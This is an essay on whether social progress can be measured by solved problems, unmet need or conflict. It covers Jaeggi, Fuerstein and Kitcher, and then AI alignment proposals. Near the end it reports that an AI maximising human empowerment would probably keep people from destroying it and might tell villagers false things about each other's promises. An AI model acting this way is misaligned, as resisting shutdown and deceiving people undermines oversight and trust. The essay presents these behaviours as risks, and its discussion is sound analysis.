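A language model could apply Bacchi's first question to thousands of laws and budgets and list what each treats as the cause of the problem. It would probably be worse at finding what they all leave out, because most of its training texts may leave out the same thing. So it would help more with descriptions of a problem that people already argue over in public than with ones nobody has yet proposed.

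### Judging how a society learns

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher at Humboldt University in Berlin, tries to avoid these difficulties by looking at how a society changes rather than where it ends up. She belongs to the Frankfurt School tradition of critical theory, which studies societies in order to free people from domination. Her book *Progress and Regression* (2025) acknowledges that Europeans often used the idea of progress to justify ruling people they considered backward. She wants a standard that doesn't rank societies by how closely they resemble Western ones.

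Jaeggi sees progress as a process of learning from experience. She remarks that if she woke up one morning able to fly, it would be odd to say she had made progress in flying, even if she had always wanted to, because she would not have learned anything. Regression is learning that has gone wrong, for example when people shut out experiences that conflict with their beliefs, or lose an ability they once had to solve problems.

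The problems that matter on this account are second-order problems, which are failures in a society's means of solving problems. Jaeggi's example is a farming society struck by drought. The food shortage is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still doesn't build storehouses, something in its institutions or beliefs is stopping it from responding, which is a second-order problem. As a modern case, she cites a governor of Utah who called on people to pray as the Colorado River dried up.

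This differs from counting solved problems. For example, three equally severe droughts might hit each of two countries. In the first, they kill 9,000 people, then 4,000, then 1,000, because the government builds more grain stores and improves its warnings after each one. In the second, each drought kills 3,000. The second country has lost fewer people, 9,000 against 14,000, but only the first has made progress in Jaeggi's sense. A program could look for this kind of learning by checking whether the same disaster recurs, whether governments act on the findings of inquiries, and whether critics can speak without punishment.

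Jaeggi's approach challenges premise 2, since a designer who judged only the quality of learning would seem not to need a list of problems. But people can learn to do terrible things. A secret police force that once took 30 days to find the organizers of a protest may learn to do it in three. One of Jaeggi's critics cites the Wannsee Conference of 1942, at which Nazi officials drew on what they had learned to plan the murder of Europe's Jews. Jaeggi classes fascism as regression, and she could say that the Nazis shut out their victims' experience. They did, but this condemns them only if the victims' experience ought to count, which is again a judgement about whose trouble matters.

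### The critics of 2025 and 2026

Fuerstein asks how Jaeggi can tell the problems of the oppressed from the problems of their oppressors. Supporters of Donald Trump, for example, regard immigration as a problem and think they have learned from recent history to restrict it. Fuerstein agrees with Jaeggi that they are badly wrong, but explains their error by citing particular facts and values concerning immigration. The judgment that these voters have failed to learn depends on that explanation, so it can't replace those facts and values as the account of why they are wrong.

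Jaeggi answers that such movements deny reality, for instance by treating the traditional family as natural after changes in how people live have shown that it isn't. This has some force against people whose case depends on a false belief. But as Fuerstein points out, someone can accept that no division of roles between men and women is natural and still prefer a society with traditional roles. That person isn't denying any fact, so to call the preference regressive, we would have to say what is wrong with it.

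Suttner (2025), in *After Progress and Before*, finds a similar gap at an earlier stage. Jaeggi derives progress from overcoming crises, and she treats crises as existing whatever anyone thinks of them. But whether people see a situation as a crisis depends on their standpoint. A strike that shuts every factory in a city may be a crisis for the owners and the first hopeful event in years for the workers. A program that began by listing a society's crises would therefore already reflect somebody's standpoint.

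The sociologist Peter Wagner doubts that anyone can separate solving problems from pursuing goals. Most European societies, for example, are tackling climate change partly by aiming for net zero emissions. Wagner also thinks Jaeggi's theory depends almost entirely on the word "enrichment". All problem-solving draws on some knowledge and experience, so only enrichment separates progressive learning from other kinds, and Jaeggi doesn't explain how to recognize it.

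He tests the idea on western Europe after the Second World War. Employers and workers learned to cooperate, and most people became richer and more secure, which looks like enriching experience. But the same growth also looks like a blockage, because it used up natural resources on a huge scale and relied on Western dominance over other regions, which has made the ecological crisis harder to resolve. Jaeggi grants that people can often tell the two apart only with hindsight, which is a serious limitation for anyone who has to publish a figure every year.

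Wagner would keep standards with some substantive content. He regards famine as a failure to meet material needs and war as a failure to settle how people are to live together, which is close to using unmet need and conflict as indicators. He expects people to keep arguing about what counts as a good solution, but thinks they would argue just as much about whether a society had learned well, so Jaeggi gains nothing by judging the process instead of the results.

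Wiersma (2026), in *Progress, Objectivism, and Philosophy of History*, is more sympathetic to Jaeggi. Amy Allen had criticized critical theorists for relying on the belief that their own society is a product of past progress. Wiersma thinks Jaeggi can avoid this criticism because her theory doesn't have to call one form of life superior to another. But Jaeggi still has to say what makes a procedure for solving second-order problems successful, and Wiersma thinks this forces her to accept either a form of objectivism or a progressive reading of history.

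The grain stores illustrate the two options. Jaeggi could say that a society which investigates its famines does better than one that only prays for rain, whatever its members believe. She would then be relying on a standard independent of every society, the kind that moral realists defend and pragmatists usually hope to avoid. Or she could say that investigation is the method people arrived at after others had failed. But then she would have to assume that the change from prayer to investigation was an improvement, when the theory was supposed to determine which changes are improvements.

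Jaeggi's earlier work raises the same difficulty. According to New Left Review, she argued that a successful form of life finds "the appropriate solution" to its problem and deals rationally with crises. Someone who thinks prayer is the appropriate response to drought would judge different societies successful than someone who does not.

Jaeggi says openly that progress is a thick concept: calling something progress both describes it and judges it, as calling something "cruel" does. But she leaves unclear which values her judgements rest on, so a designer who wanted to turn her theory into an indicator would have to supply them.

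Her idea is still useful where people already agree on what the problem is. Nobody needs a theory of learning to know that deaths from drought are bad, but it is worth asking whether a government handles each drought better than the last. An indicator of learning would add information to a measure of unmet need but could not replace it.

### Satisfaction after reflection

Fuerstein defends an alternative, drawn from Dewey, that judges results and admits it relies on values. On this view, progress occurs when people become more satisfied with the social order, provided their satisfaction would survive reflection. They must have considered the social order with good information and with sympathy for others it affects. Fuerstein calls this deep satisfaction. Someone who is content only because a newspaper misled them does not have deep satisfaction.

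Fuerstein's main illustration is the women's movement of the twentieth century. As cities grew and office work expanded, more women could imagine careers of their own, and the old division of labour began to frustrate them in a new way. Activists gave them words for what was wrong and arguments for changing it. Laws changed, as did what many men wanted and expected. Fuerstein counts this as progress because, after argument and experience, some of women's frustration had gone and people endorsed the new arrangements. No one needed a picture of perfect equality, and another society could be deeply satisfied with a different division of work at home.

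Deep satisfaction would be difficult to measure, since an ordinary survey records how satisfied people are now, regardless of what they know. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, ten are barred from using the main well. In a first survey, all 90 of the others say they are satisfied with how the village is run, and so do six of the ten, who have never known anything else. The villagers then spend a month learning why the rule exists and what it is like to carry water from the river. In a second survey, only 40 people are satisfied, all of them from the 90. A researcher who compared the two surveys would conclude that the village had become much worse, when the rule was the same and the villagers had only learned more about an existing wrong. To measure progress, the researcher would have to compare answers that people gave after similar reflection, before and after a change in the rule,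 and no such answers exist for most of history.

The theory is clear at the first entry point, where everyone's frustrations count equally. The people who have a problem get to describe it, once they have thought and talked about it. The theory is less definite about urgency. Deeper and more widespread frustration presumably matters more, but Fuerstein offers no scale for comparing the misery of a few with the irritation of many.

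White nationalists are frustrated too, so the theory needs a reason why their frustration should not block reform. Fuerstein predicts that their views would not survive honest conversation among people who treat one another as equals, because those views depend on falsehoods about immigrants. This may well be right about most of them. But if some kept their views after any amount of conversation, ignorance could no longer explain their frustration. The theory would then have to rely on the principle that no one is entitled to satisfaction that undermines other people's equal standing.

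Fuerstein accepts that equality is a substantive liberal value and that judging countries by it will often, awkwardly, favour Western ones. By this standard, for example, Sweden treats women better than Pakistan does. Fuerstein calls this tendency a weak form of hegemony, but insists that it gives nobody a licence to coerce or colonize. Conservatives can still reject the standard. They may deny that everyone's concerns matter equally, though few now say so openly, or they may say that unhappy people should adapt to tradition rather than expect it to change. Either way, the dispute is about values, as the original argument implies.

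### When are values harmless?

Defenders of the problem-solving view have three good replies left. Each accepts that values enter and denies that they do much damage.

Some values are so widely shared that relying on them takes no side in any live dispute. This objection to the step from premise 3 to step 4 succeeds for the least disputed needs, such as treatment for a child with cholera. It also covers the second entry point, how a problem is described, for the plainest harms, because people rarely argue about how to describe a child's death from cholera. It does not cover urgency, because people who agree that cholera and burglary are both bad may disagree about which the government should deal with first.

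Relying on agreement about what counts as a problem works least well when people disagree about whose problems count. Slaveholders agreed that hunger and flogging were bad to suffer, but denied that it mattered much when slaves suffered them. A defender can reply that we should look for agreement among everyone affected, and that slavery never had universal support because the slaves themselves opposed it. That is a good answer to the claim that slavery was simply accepted in its time. But someone still has to decide whom to ask, and in 1800 most people conducting such a survey would have left out the slaves.

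Dewey replies that values can enter as hypotheses, which people revise when they live with the results and find them unsatisfactory. This reply works best for descriptions of problems. City officials who began by treating teenage pregnancy as a failure of self-control could discover that lectures made no difference, notice how many of the fathers were adults, and change their view of the problem. People can also revise their priorities, for example when officials learn that a problem they had ranked low was causing several others.

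But people revise a value only when something prompts them to, and people whose trouble doesn't count may have no way to prompt anyone. Woolman's unease over the sale of a slave eventually led him to campaign against slavery, but most of his contemporaries wrote or read contracts for such sales without unease. Revision also needs some way to tell a better value from a merely newer one, which is another form of Wiersma's question to Jaeggi. Dewey would say that people can tell by living with the new value, and often they can. But if only the people who live comfortably under a rule get to judge it, they will probably find it satisfactory.

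The last reply is that values do little harm if researchers state them. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who led a famous study of race relations in the United States, thought social scientists could not avoid value premises and should therefore announce them. Stating values helps most with judgments about how urgent each problem is. If an index publishes its weights along with the separate figures, a reader who thinks housing matters twice as much as the designers did can easily recalculate the total, and an AI system could do it for any reader who asked. Stating values helps less with how problems are described, because designers can state only the assumptions they have noticed, and Bacchi's method is meant to uncover the many that go unnoticed.

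Designers can also state whom they have counted, which is worth doing but doesn't bring in the people left out. From 1901, the Australian constitution stated explicitly that Aboriginal people were not to be counted in the country's population, and the rule stood for 66 years. Because the exclusion was written openly, campaigners had a specific sentence to oppose, and in 1967 more than 90 per cent of voters agreed to delete it.

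## Who should decide what counts as a problem?

Philip Kitcher thinks the people affected by a situation should decide together whether it is a problem. His book *Moral Progress* (2021) sets out a procedure for this, which he calls democratic contractualism. He hopes it will make future moral progress "less chancy and less bloody".

### From complaint to resolution

Kellogg's review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022) lists the procedure's eleven principles. They are abstract, but one complaint can show how they work. In an imaginary fishing town, only men may hold boat licences. A widow wants to keep running her husband's boat, and the harbour committee refuses to let her.

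Her resentment is enough to make the rule provisionally problematic. The town can't investigate every complaint at once, so it has to decide which are urgent. Her complaint is urgent if well-informed representatives of the town's different points of view, who start out sympathetic to her, would agree that it is.

The town then holds a conversation, which in the ideal case meets three conditions:

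- Everyone with a stake has their perspective represented, including the widow, the licence holders, their crews and the families who live off the catch.
- Participants consider only proposals and arguments that fit the best available information. If a skipper says women can't handle a boat in winter, and accident records from a nearby port show that they can, he has to drop the point.
- Participants are mutually engaged, which means they respond to one another's needs and feelings as well as to their arguments.

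The rule really is a problem if such a conversation would conclude that it is. A new rule resolves the problem if people would endorse the change in a conversation that includes those with a stake in the old situation or the new one. If the town opened licences to anyone who could pay, a large company might buy them all and put crews out of work, so those crews must have a say too. The change counts as progress only if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified resolutions. Nobody can observe an endless series, so any verdict of progress is provisional.

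The principle for choosing among urgent complaints is weak, because the town violates it only if it takes up one complaint and passes over another that every representative ranked higher. If 39 of 40 representatives think boat licences matter more than harbour parking and one disagrees, the town may still investigate parking first, as long as both complaints are urgent. The procedure therefore doesn't supply the weights that a single index of problems would need.

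Another principle protects people whom others refuse to hear. If the skippers say they needn't listen to the widow because the sea is no place for women, the town has to hold a second inquiry into whether that belief is justified.

### When nobody complains

Kitcher distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which people complain and others ignore them, from problems of false consciousness. In the second kind, a community reserves some ways of life for one group, and at least some of the people it shuts out agree that those lives are not for them. For example, perhaps no woman in the town has ever thought of asking for a licence.

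He adds a periodic review for such cases. Even when nobody complains, a society should check whether it can justify its restrictions on what different groups may aspire to. People decide where to start by estimating how much suffering and confinement each restriction would cause if the belief behind it were wrong. A custom that keeps 2,000 girls from learning a trade would probably come before one that keeps 15 boys out of a dance class. According to *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress* (Testini, 2024), Kitcher's main tool for the review is the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed to test Victorian beliefs about the sexes. The town could, for example, open places on its boats to girls for five years and see how many apply and how they do.

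The review would give the designer of any complaints-based indicator a second list, which includes restrictions that nobody has questioned. If the town has 40 customs that treat men and women differently, and women have complained about four, the review would examine all 40 rather than only those four. If it finds ten unjustified, including the four, the number of known problems rises from four to ten although no custom has changed. The designer should therefore report problems found by review separately from complaints, or a town would seem to be getting worse because it had examined its customs.

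### Conversation and power

*Moral Progress* also includes comments by three philosophers, Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. One of them objects, in a passage Kellogg quotes, that much moral progress has been "a history of power" and not fundamentally a history of conversation. On this view, dominant groups use power against the people they oppress, and the oppressed eventually seize some of that power.

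The campaign for women's suffrage in the United States is a good test case for this question. In 1872, officials in St. Louis refused to register Virginia Minor to vote. She appealed to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices ruled against her. Women went on arguing, marching and organizing for more than four decades. During the First World War, so many of them took jobs that it became harder to call women too fragile for public life. In August 1920, Tennessee became the last state needed to ratify the Nineteenth Amendment.

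According to Kellogg, Kitcher replies that men made a correctable error when they failed to invite the suffragists to converse. He thinks past progress would have been faster and more thorough if people had used his method. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the long struggle was the best way to win the vote, but it doesn't explain how people without power can get the powerful to talk with them. A man who benefits from excluding women may already know that they want to be heard. Testini raises a related worry, that people often know what is right but lack the will to do it.

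Persuasion and power are also hard to separate in practice. Harry Burn cast the deciding vote for women's suffrage in the Tennessee House, changing sides after his mother wrote to him in favour of it. But by then women could already vote in many other states, and both parties wanted their support.

Kellogg thinks people's settled preferences rest on habits, and that conflict can disturb habits that talk leaves alone. In his view, neither conversation nor the seizing of power explains why these preferences change. His example is Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who built a device that let patients end their own lives and went to prison for homicide in 1999. The case moved the American debate beyond whether such deaths were suicide or homicide, and several places have since permitted assisted death under special conditions. Thomas (2014), in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors*, had already criticized Kitcher's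 earlier work for paying too much attention to what goes on in people's minds and too little to their surroundings. In the fishing town, for example, a nursery beside the harbour might change more minds about women working at sea than a month of meetings.

The suffragists also faced opposition from other women, which is the subject of Wilson's *Does False Consciousness Necessarily Preclude Moral Blameworthiness?*. In 1895, Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum, open to both sexes, on whether women should vote in local elections. About 22,200 of the 23,000 women who took part voted yes. Opponents had urged women to stay at home, and afterwards they cited the low turnout as proof that women did not want the vote. A program that treated silence as contentment would have reached the same conclusion. Kitcher's procedure would include the women who opposed suffrage in the conversation, but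 they could not speak for everyone who stayed at home.

### Could a good procedure be all there is to progress?

An indicator could measure progress by checking how people reached their decisions if following the right procedure were enough to make a change progressive. In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (*Inquiry*, 2023), Lane examines whether it is enough, using Kitcher's procedure as the test case.

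Lane borrows a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. Sometimes we have an independent standard for a good result and a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the slices will be equal. Sometimes we have a standard but only a fallible procedure, such as a criminal trial, which can convict an innocent person. A fair lottery has no independent standard, and the winner is rightful because the draw was fair. Pure proceduralism about moral progress treats progress like the lottery, so a change is progressive because it came from the right procedure, whatever the change is.

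Lane tests this against two ordinary beliefs about moral progress. The first is that we do wrong if we could easily make progress and don't. Suppose everyone in the fishing town, women included, accepts the licence rule. Kitcher says the town should review it anyway. But the pure view has no standard outside the procedure by which the rule could be wrong, and nobody has made a complaint to start the procedure. Pointing out that women learned to accept the rule in an unfair society doesn't help, because they might have accepted it in a fair one too. Lane concludes that a pure proceduralist must either give up the duty to make progress where nobody complains or bring in an outside standard. Lane would give up the duty, arguing that people almost always need someone to tell them that something is morally wrong.

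This would be a bad trade-off for anyone designing an indicator. It would remove the reason for the periodic review. The most thoroughly silenced society would then have no recorded problems and no duty to look for any.

The second belief is that moral progress matters in itself, so putting a bookshelf in alphabetical order is not moral progress, however carefully the owners discussed it. Kitcher can say that his procedure matters because it serves a lasting human need, since people with limited altruism keep getting in one another's way. Lane replies that this shows why the procedure is useful to us, not why its results are morally better. Kitcher could answer that asking what serves people's interests is better than asking what matters in itself, but Lane thinks this assumes the view it is meant to support.

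Despite these difficulties, Lane considers pure proceduralism "an exciting open question". Moral facts may resemble facts about money and marriage, which exist because people take part in a shared practice. If so, a conversation might create new moral facts instead of discovering them.

Testini points out that the ideal conversation already seems to assume that everyone has an equal right to take part, which is itself a moral judgement. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) argues that Jaeggi has not justified judging only the process of change, and he sees nothing wrong with calling particular changes progress. For now, it is safer to treat a good procedure like a fair trial, which gives us a reason to trust the result but doesn't make it right. An indicator of how people decide would still need measures of what happened to them afterwards.

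### How much should experts decide?

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, doubted that the public could do what democratic theory required of it. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that modern society was too large and complicated for citizens to know directly, so they relied on simplified pictures of it. He proposed that each federal department have a bureau of experts to gather facts for officials, but that these experts have no power over policy. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he limited the role of ordinary citizens mostly to supporting or opposing the people in charge when a crisis arose.

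John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but not the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he replied that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought experts who lost touch with ordinary people would become a class with its own interests and no longer know what needed fixing.

Dewey's comparison works well for troubles that people can feel, but less well for lead in drinking water, which a chemist can detect long before any family notices the damage. The chemist's reading doesn't determine what the town should do, though. Families may prefer new pipes to bottled water, or may fear that their landlords will raise the rent to pay for the work, and no one will learn this unless the families are part of the discussion.

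James Liszka, whose seven features of an important problem appeared earlier, has recently proposed a three-part design for problem-solving that accommodates both sides of this dispute. In conversation, people come to understand what the problem is. In inquiry, they look for solutions that would work, with experts contributing most. In deliberation, those affected agree on which solution to try. All three parts follow the same five rules: include everyone who suffers from the problem or has a stake in it, coerce nobody, speak honestly and give reasons, let all take part as equals, and aim for consensus.

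Liszka also names three roles: grievants, who want something that a barrier keeps from them; blockers, who are on the other side of the barrier; and brokers, who have the authority to settle the matter. Kitcher would have the participants decide whether a grievance is a real problem. Liszka observes that many institutions leave this to supposedly neutral brokers because grievants and blockers rarely agree. He illustrates parts of the process with the US Supreme Court, where judges question both sides and then rule. Minor's case shows the danger of relying on brokers, since all nine were men, who already had the vote. But if the town required consensus instead, one skipper could keep the widow's complaint from counting as a problem by refusing to agree.

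Liszka inferred his rules from the ways existing practices fail. He doesn't claim to have proved that they are right, and he thinks people will have to test them by using them.

It is also unclear who is fit to join the conversation. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, finds a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. Somebody would have to select the sympathetic and well-informed people, and a committee could turn the widow away for being too angry. But if everyone may speak, some will not be sympathetic, and the conversation will fall short of Kitcher's ideal.

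### An AI system that proposes the agenda

An AI system that searched a city's records for problems would do a similar job to one of Lippmann's bureaus, and it could widen the agenda considerably. It might find, for example, that deaf residents rarely appear in the complaint records because the city takes complaints only by telephone. It could translate letters that nobody at city hall can read, or list every local rule that treats two groups differently and the date when anyone last examined it. In Kitcher's scheme most of this would belong to the periodic review, because a program's flag is not a complaint from someone who resents the rule.

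The same system could also let whoever designs its score set the agenda without the people affected. Suppose it scores 400 possible problems and the council discusses the top 20. The 60 residents of a caravan park have lost their only bus, and their problem ranks 35th. They can still complain, but officials will tell them that, according to the data, other problems are more urgent.

A sensible rule would let the system add problems to the agenda but never remove one that a person has raised. The council would also need to list the system's flags separately from people's complaints, because 12 complaints could be overlooked among 500 automatic flags even if nobody deleted any. For each flag, the council should then ask the people concerned whether they have the problem and whether the flag describes it correctly.

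Kitcher's test is what an ideal conversation would conclude, and Lane notes that Kitcher lets individuals deliberate alone if they try to follow the course the relevant group's conversation would take. Some designers may therefore want a language model to predict the conversation in place of a meeting. The prediction would take seconds and might well alert a council to objections it had missed. But what the model learned about people who are seldom heard would come mostly from other people's writing, and they would not be there to correct it. Mutual engagement is also supposed to change the participants, and a councillor who reads a predicted complaint has not had to face anyone. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann wonders whether even a video call can arouse sympathy as well as a meeting in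 person. Kitcher thinks technology can help people hold these conversations.

### What an auditor could check

Some parts of the procedure leave records that a person or a program could examine.

| Part of the procedure | What an auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Which groups took part and how long each spoke | Whether the list of affected groups was complete |
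| Information | Whether factual claims matched the evidence available | Whether anyone had looked for the evidence that mattered |
| Mutual engagement | Whether people answered one another's points | Whether they cared about one another |
| Complaints | How many people made, how many got a hearing, and how long they waited | What people never said |
| Periodic review | Which restrictions people examined, and when | Whether they judged them correctly |
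| Lasting endorsement | Whether the decision has survived so far | Whether people would always keep it |

Any measure of inclusion depends on whom the auditor regards as affected, even though inclusion looks the easiest to measure. For example, a panel of 20 people might discuss a new reservoir, with 15 members from the city and five from the valley it would flood. If the reservoir affects 75,000 people in the city and 25,000 in the valley, each group has exactly its share of seats. But if it would also dry out the pastures of 20,000 herders downstream, a sixth of the affected people have no seat. Kitcher wants future generations represented as well. They can't attend or choose a delegate, so an auditor could check only that somebody spoke for them.

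Kitcher told Hermann that France had made a good start with its Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought together 150 people, chosen mainly by lot, in 2019 and 2020. An auditor could compare the members with the French population by age, sex and region, and count how many of the convention's 149 proposals the government adopted. At their last session, in 2021, the members themselves gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals.

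Mutual engagement is the hardest part to check. A program could count interruptions or test whether people can restate an opponent's view fairly, but a skilled negotiator would pass both tests without caring about anyone. People would also learn to perform well once they knew what the program measured. The periodic review has the same weakness. A council that wanted a good score could review 40 customs in an afternoon and record them all as justified. An auditor could see from the minutes that this was too fast, but someone would have to repeat the review with the people who live under those customs to find out which were unjustified.

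## Have AI researchers made conflict or need an objective?

Researchers who work on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people want, usually ask which values a system should follow. A few have started instead from the problems of living together, or from what people need to pursue their own aims. Their proposals are mostly theory, but they give some idea of what an AI system would do if conflict or need were its objective. Each raises the questions of what the system would measure, who decided what to include, and what would happen to a group whose problems nobody had included.

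### Managing disagreement instead of ending it

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the fullest pragmatist proposal in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. The title comes from Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours rather than to getting a clearer view of something "true and deep".

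Leibo and colleagues reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the idea that people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one set of values. Some plans for AI safety depend on this idea. In 2004, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues reply that many disagreements persist however much education and information people have. That doesn't refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that nobody has observed, but it is a good reason not to make AI safety depend on people agreeing.

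Their alternative draws on a contrast made by the blogger Scott Alexander between "mistake theory", in which people disagree because somebody has made an error, and "conflict theory", in which their interests or values clash. Leibo and colleagues side with conflict theory, but they emphasize the customs and institutions that let opponents live together, while Alexander emphasizes dominant groups that rule by coercion. They also draw on research on cultural evolution, which studies how customs spread and change, for the idea that people often follow useful customs without knowing why they work. People may punish a breach of a pointless rule just as they punish a breach of one that prevents fights, so they can't easily tell the two rules apart.

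The resulting appropriateness framework rests on a longer theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024). In this theory, a convention is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. Behaviour becomes a norm when people across a society, strangers included, conventionally use sanctions to encourage it. What is appropriate depends on the setting, so a crude joke may suit a comedy-writing assistant but not a technical support line. The theory treats this shared sense of what is appropriate as a technology for resolving conflict, so it is close to the cost reading of Kitcher's theory.

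The 2025 paper turns the theory into four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** the AI system has information about where it is, what roles people have and what the local customs are.
- **Community customization:** communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval.
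- **Polycentric governance:** users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over the system, so no single body controls it.

Success would mean that groups with different values live together stably and flourish, because they spend less energy on quarrels. Leibo and colleagues don't name a quantity for a system to compute to check this. Their theory partly explains why. They think standards of evidence also vary between cultures, so communities might not accept the same measure.

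One possible indicator is the number of disputes that turn violent after courts, legislatures and negotiation fail to settle them. But Leibo and colleagues recognize that a society can be stable for several reasons, including respect for fair procedures, habit, the self-interest of powerful people, and coercion. Their example of coercion is the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after 1954. Southern states had also used coercion to keep schools segregated, so a measure of stability could credit both. The 2024 paper concedes that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behaviour, but it offers no measure for distinguishing good stability from bad.

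The framework has no list of troubles, so a group has to make its trouble known through sanctions or through one of the bodies that share authority. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, an AI system that recommends jobs might steer 50 members of a minority towards the worst-paid work. If everyone else approved, the feedback would be 95 per cent positive. The best argument for polycentric governance is that a regulator outside the town could still overrule the system, but the minority would first have to get the regulator's attention.

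In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) adopt the same four principles but want to make human flourishing a technical target, including health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, character and close relationships. They warn that a system that maximized wellbeing as a single quantity could become paternalistic, so they would let users and communities choose what the system pursues. People could then add problems that the designers overlooked, but this does less for someone whose problem is another user, such as a woman whose husband has set the household's assistant to keep her at home.

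### Who counts as a person?

Any count of troubles depends on whose troubles are counted. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because doing so is useful. On this view, a community can decide how the law should treat an AI system without first finding out whether the system is conscious, and can confer some of the rights and responsibilities without the others.

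Leibo and colleagues give two examples. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and recognized it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. They also imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or stop its software, as it would arrest a ship.

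This approach is sensible for ships and ownerless software, but it is more troubling when Leibo and colleagues apply it to every form of personhood. American slave law held enslaved people responsible for crimes while giving them almost no rights. That was also a partial bundle, and it was very useful to slaveholders. A pragmatist can object that it was not useful to the enslaved, but this assumes their interests matter before the community has agreed that they do. The same difficulty would arise with AI systems if any of them could be harmed.

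### Counting what people could do

The most precise proposal measures people's power to get what they might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen's capability approach. They define a goal as any condition of the world that a person might wish for. The system doesn't try to find out what people actually want. It works out what they could achieve, in three steps:

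1. For each possible goal, it estimates the person's chance of reaching it if they tried, and reduces the figure if the goal would take a long time.
2. It squares these figures, so that reliable options count for more than long shots, and adds them up.
3. It takes the logarithm of the total to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits.

Ignoring delays:

One person's power = log₂(sum of chance² over all possible goals)

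Someone who is sure of reaching any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, and each doubling of the number of goals adds one bit. Someone who is sure of one goal and has an even chance of reaching each of four others, which count for 0.25 each, has a total of 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, or 1 bit. By this measure, they have the same power as someone who is sure of two goals and has no chance of reaching any others.

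The system then combines everyone's power:

Combined power = −log₂(sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people)

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the system favours people with little power. Suppose nine people can each be sure of eight goals, and a tenth person can be sure of only one. The system can either give each of the nine 64 goals or give the tenth person a second goal.

| | Combined power if ξ = 1 | Combined power if ξ = 3 |
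|---|---|---|
| Before | −1.09 | −0.03 |
| The nine get 64 goals each | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| The tenth gets a second goal | −0.70 | 2.81 |

The system helps the nine when ξ is 1 and the tenth when ξ is 3. Heitzig and Potham prove that a high ξ strongly protects the least powerful. If ξ is 3, no gain to seven people who started with two goals each could make up for cutting another person from two goals to one. But someone has to choose ξ, which means judging how much inequality matters.

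The full objective also combines power across time and across uncertain futures, with further settings for each. The system would usually, but not always, pick the action with the best score. Heitzig and Potham expect any such metric to miss some important aspects of power, and a system that pursued only that metric could seriously damage those aspects.

This approach handles adaptive preferences well. A woman who has never thought of asking for a boat licence still has fewer options than her brother, and the metric records that even if no one complains. Heitzig and Potham also try to avoid choosing which conditions to count by including every condition that someone might desire. But the designers still have to give the system a model of the world, and it can count only the conditions that the model distinguishes.

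Suppose the model distinguishes 16 occupations and whether a person worships. Someone who is free to choose has 32 combinations, or 5 bits. If the government bans worship, 16 combinations remain, or 4 bits. If the government then opens 16 new occupations, the total returns to 5 bits, and the metric would show no loss. It gives every goal the same weight, so it can't treat worship as more important than a wider choice of jobs. If the designers had left worship out of the model, the ban wouldn't have lowered the score. Heitzig and Potham recognize that designers could choose convenient goals or too coarse a model, and call for independent testing.

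They also work out how the system would probably behave. It would avoid giving people more options than they could handle. It would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, and in one example, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it would ask once. It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because that would permanently remove the help they relied on. It might also mislead people about one another. If villagers would each repair a flood wall only if they expected the rest to turn up, the system could gain by telling everybody that the others had promised to come. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating such false beliefs.

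### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI system should not simply adopt the values of the people who use it. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. An AI system that adapted to local practice would help people get jobs this way and so help keep the practice going.

Kazeev and Phan would train AI systems to meet a minimum standard that local values cannot override. The system's objective is competence, which means actually solving the user's problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful even when doing otherwise would get better results. For example, it may not lie to persuade a patient to take her medicine. Beyond this standard, it can adapt to local views on questions such as how much adult children owe their parents.

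The floor therefore consists of standards for the AI system and does not measure how people are faring. Evaluators could check accuracy by scoring the system's forecasts, and honesty by comparing the confidence it expresses with the probabilities it computes internally. Kazeev and Phan chose the four standards themselves, though they note that leading developers already train for several similar properties. They want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it.

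Kazeev and Phan answer the possible objection that their list reflects Western values by saying that each standard has a test outside anyone's opinion. This is convincing for accuracy, since a forecast can be checked against what happens, but less convincing for competence, because someone has to decide which outcome counts as success. Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's own goal, which can harm people the user has power over.

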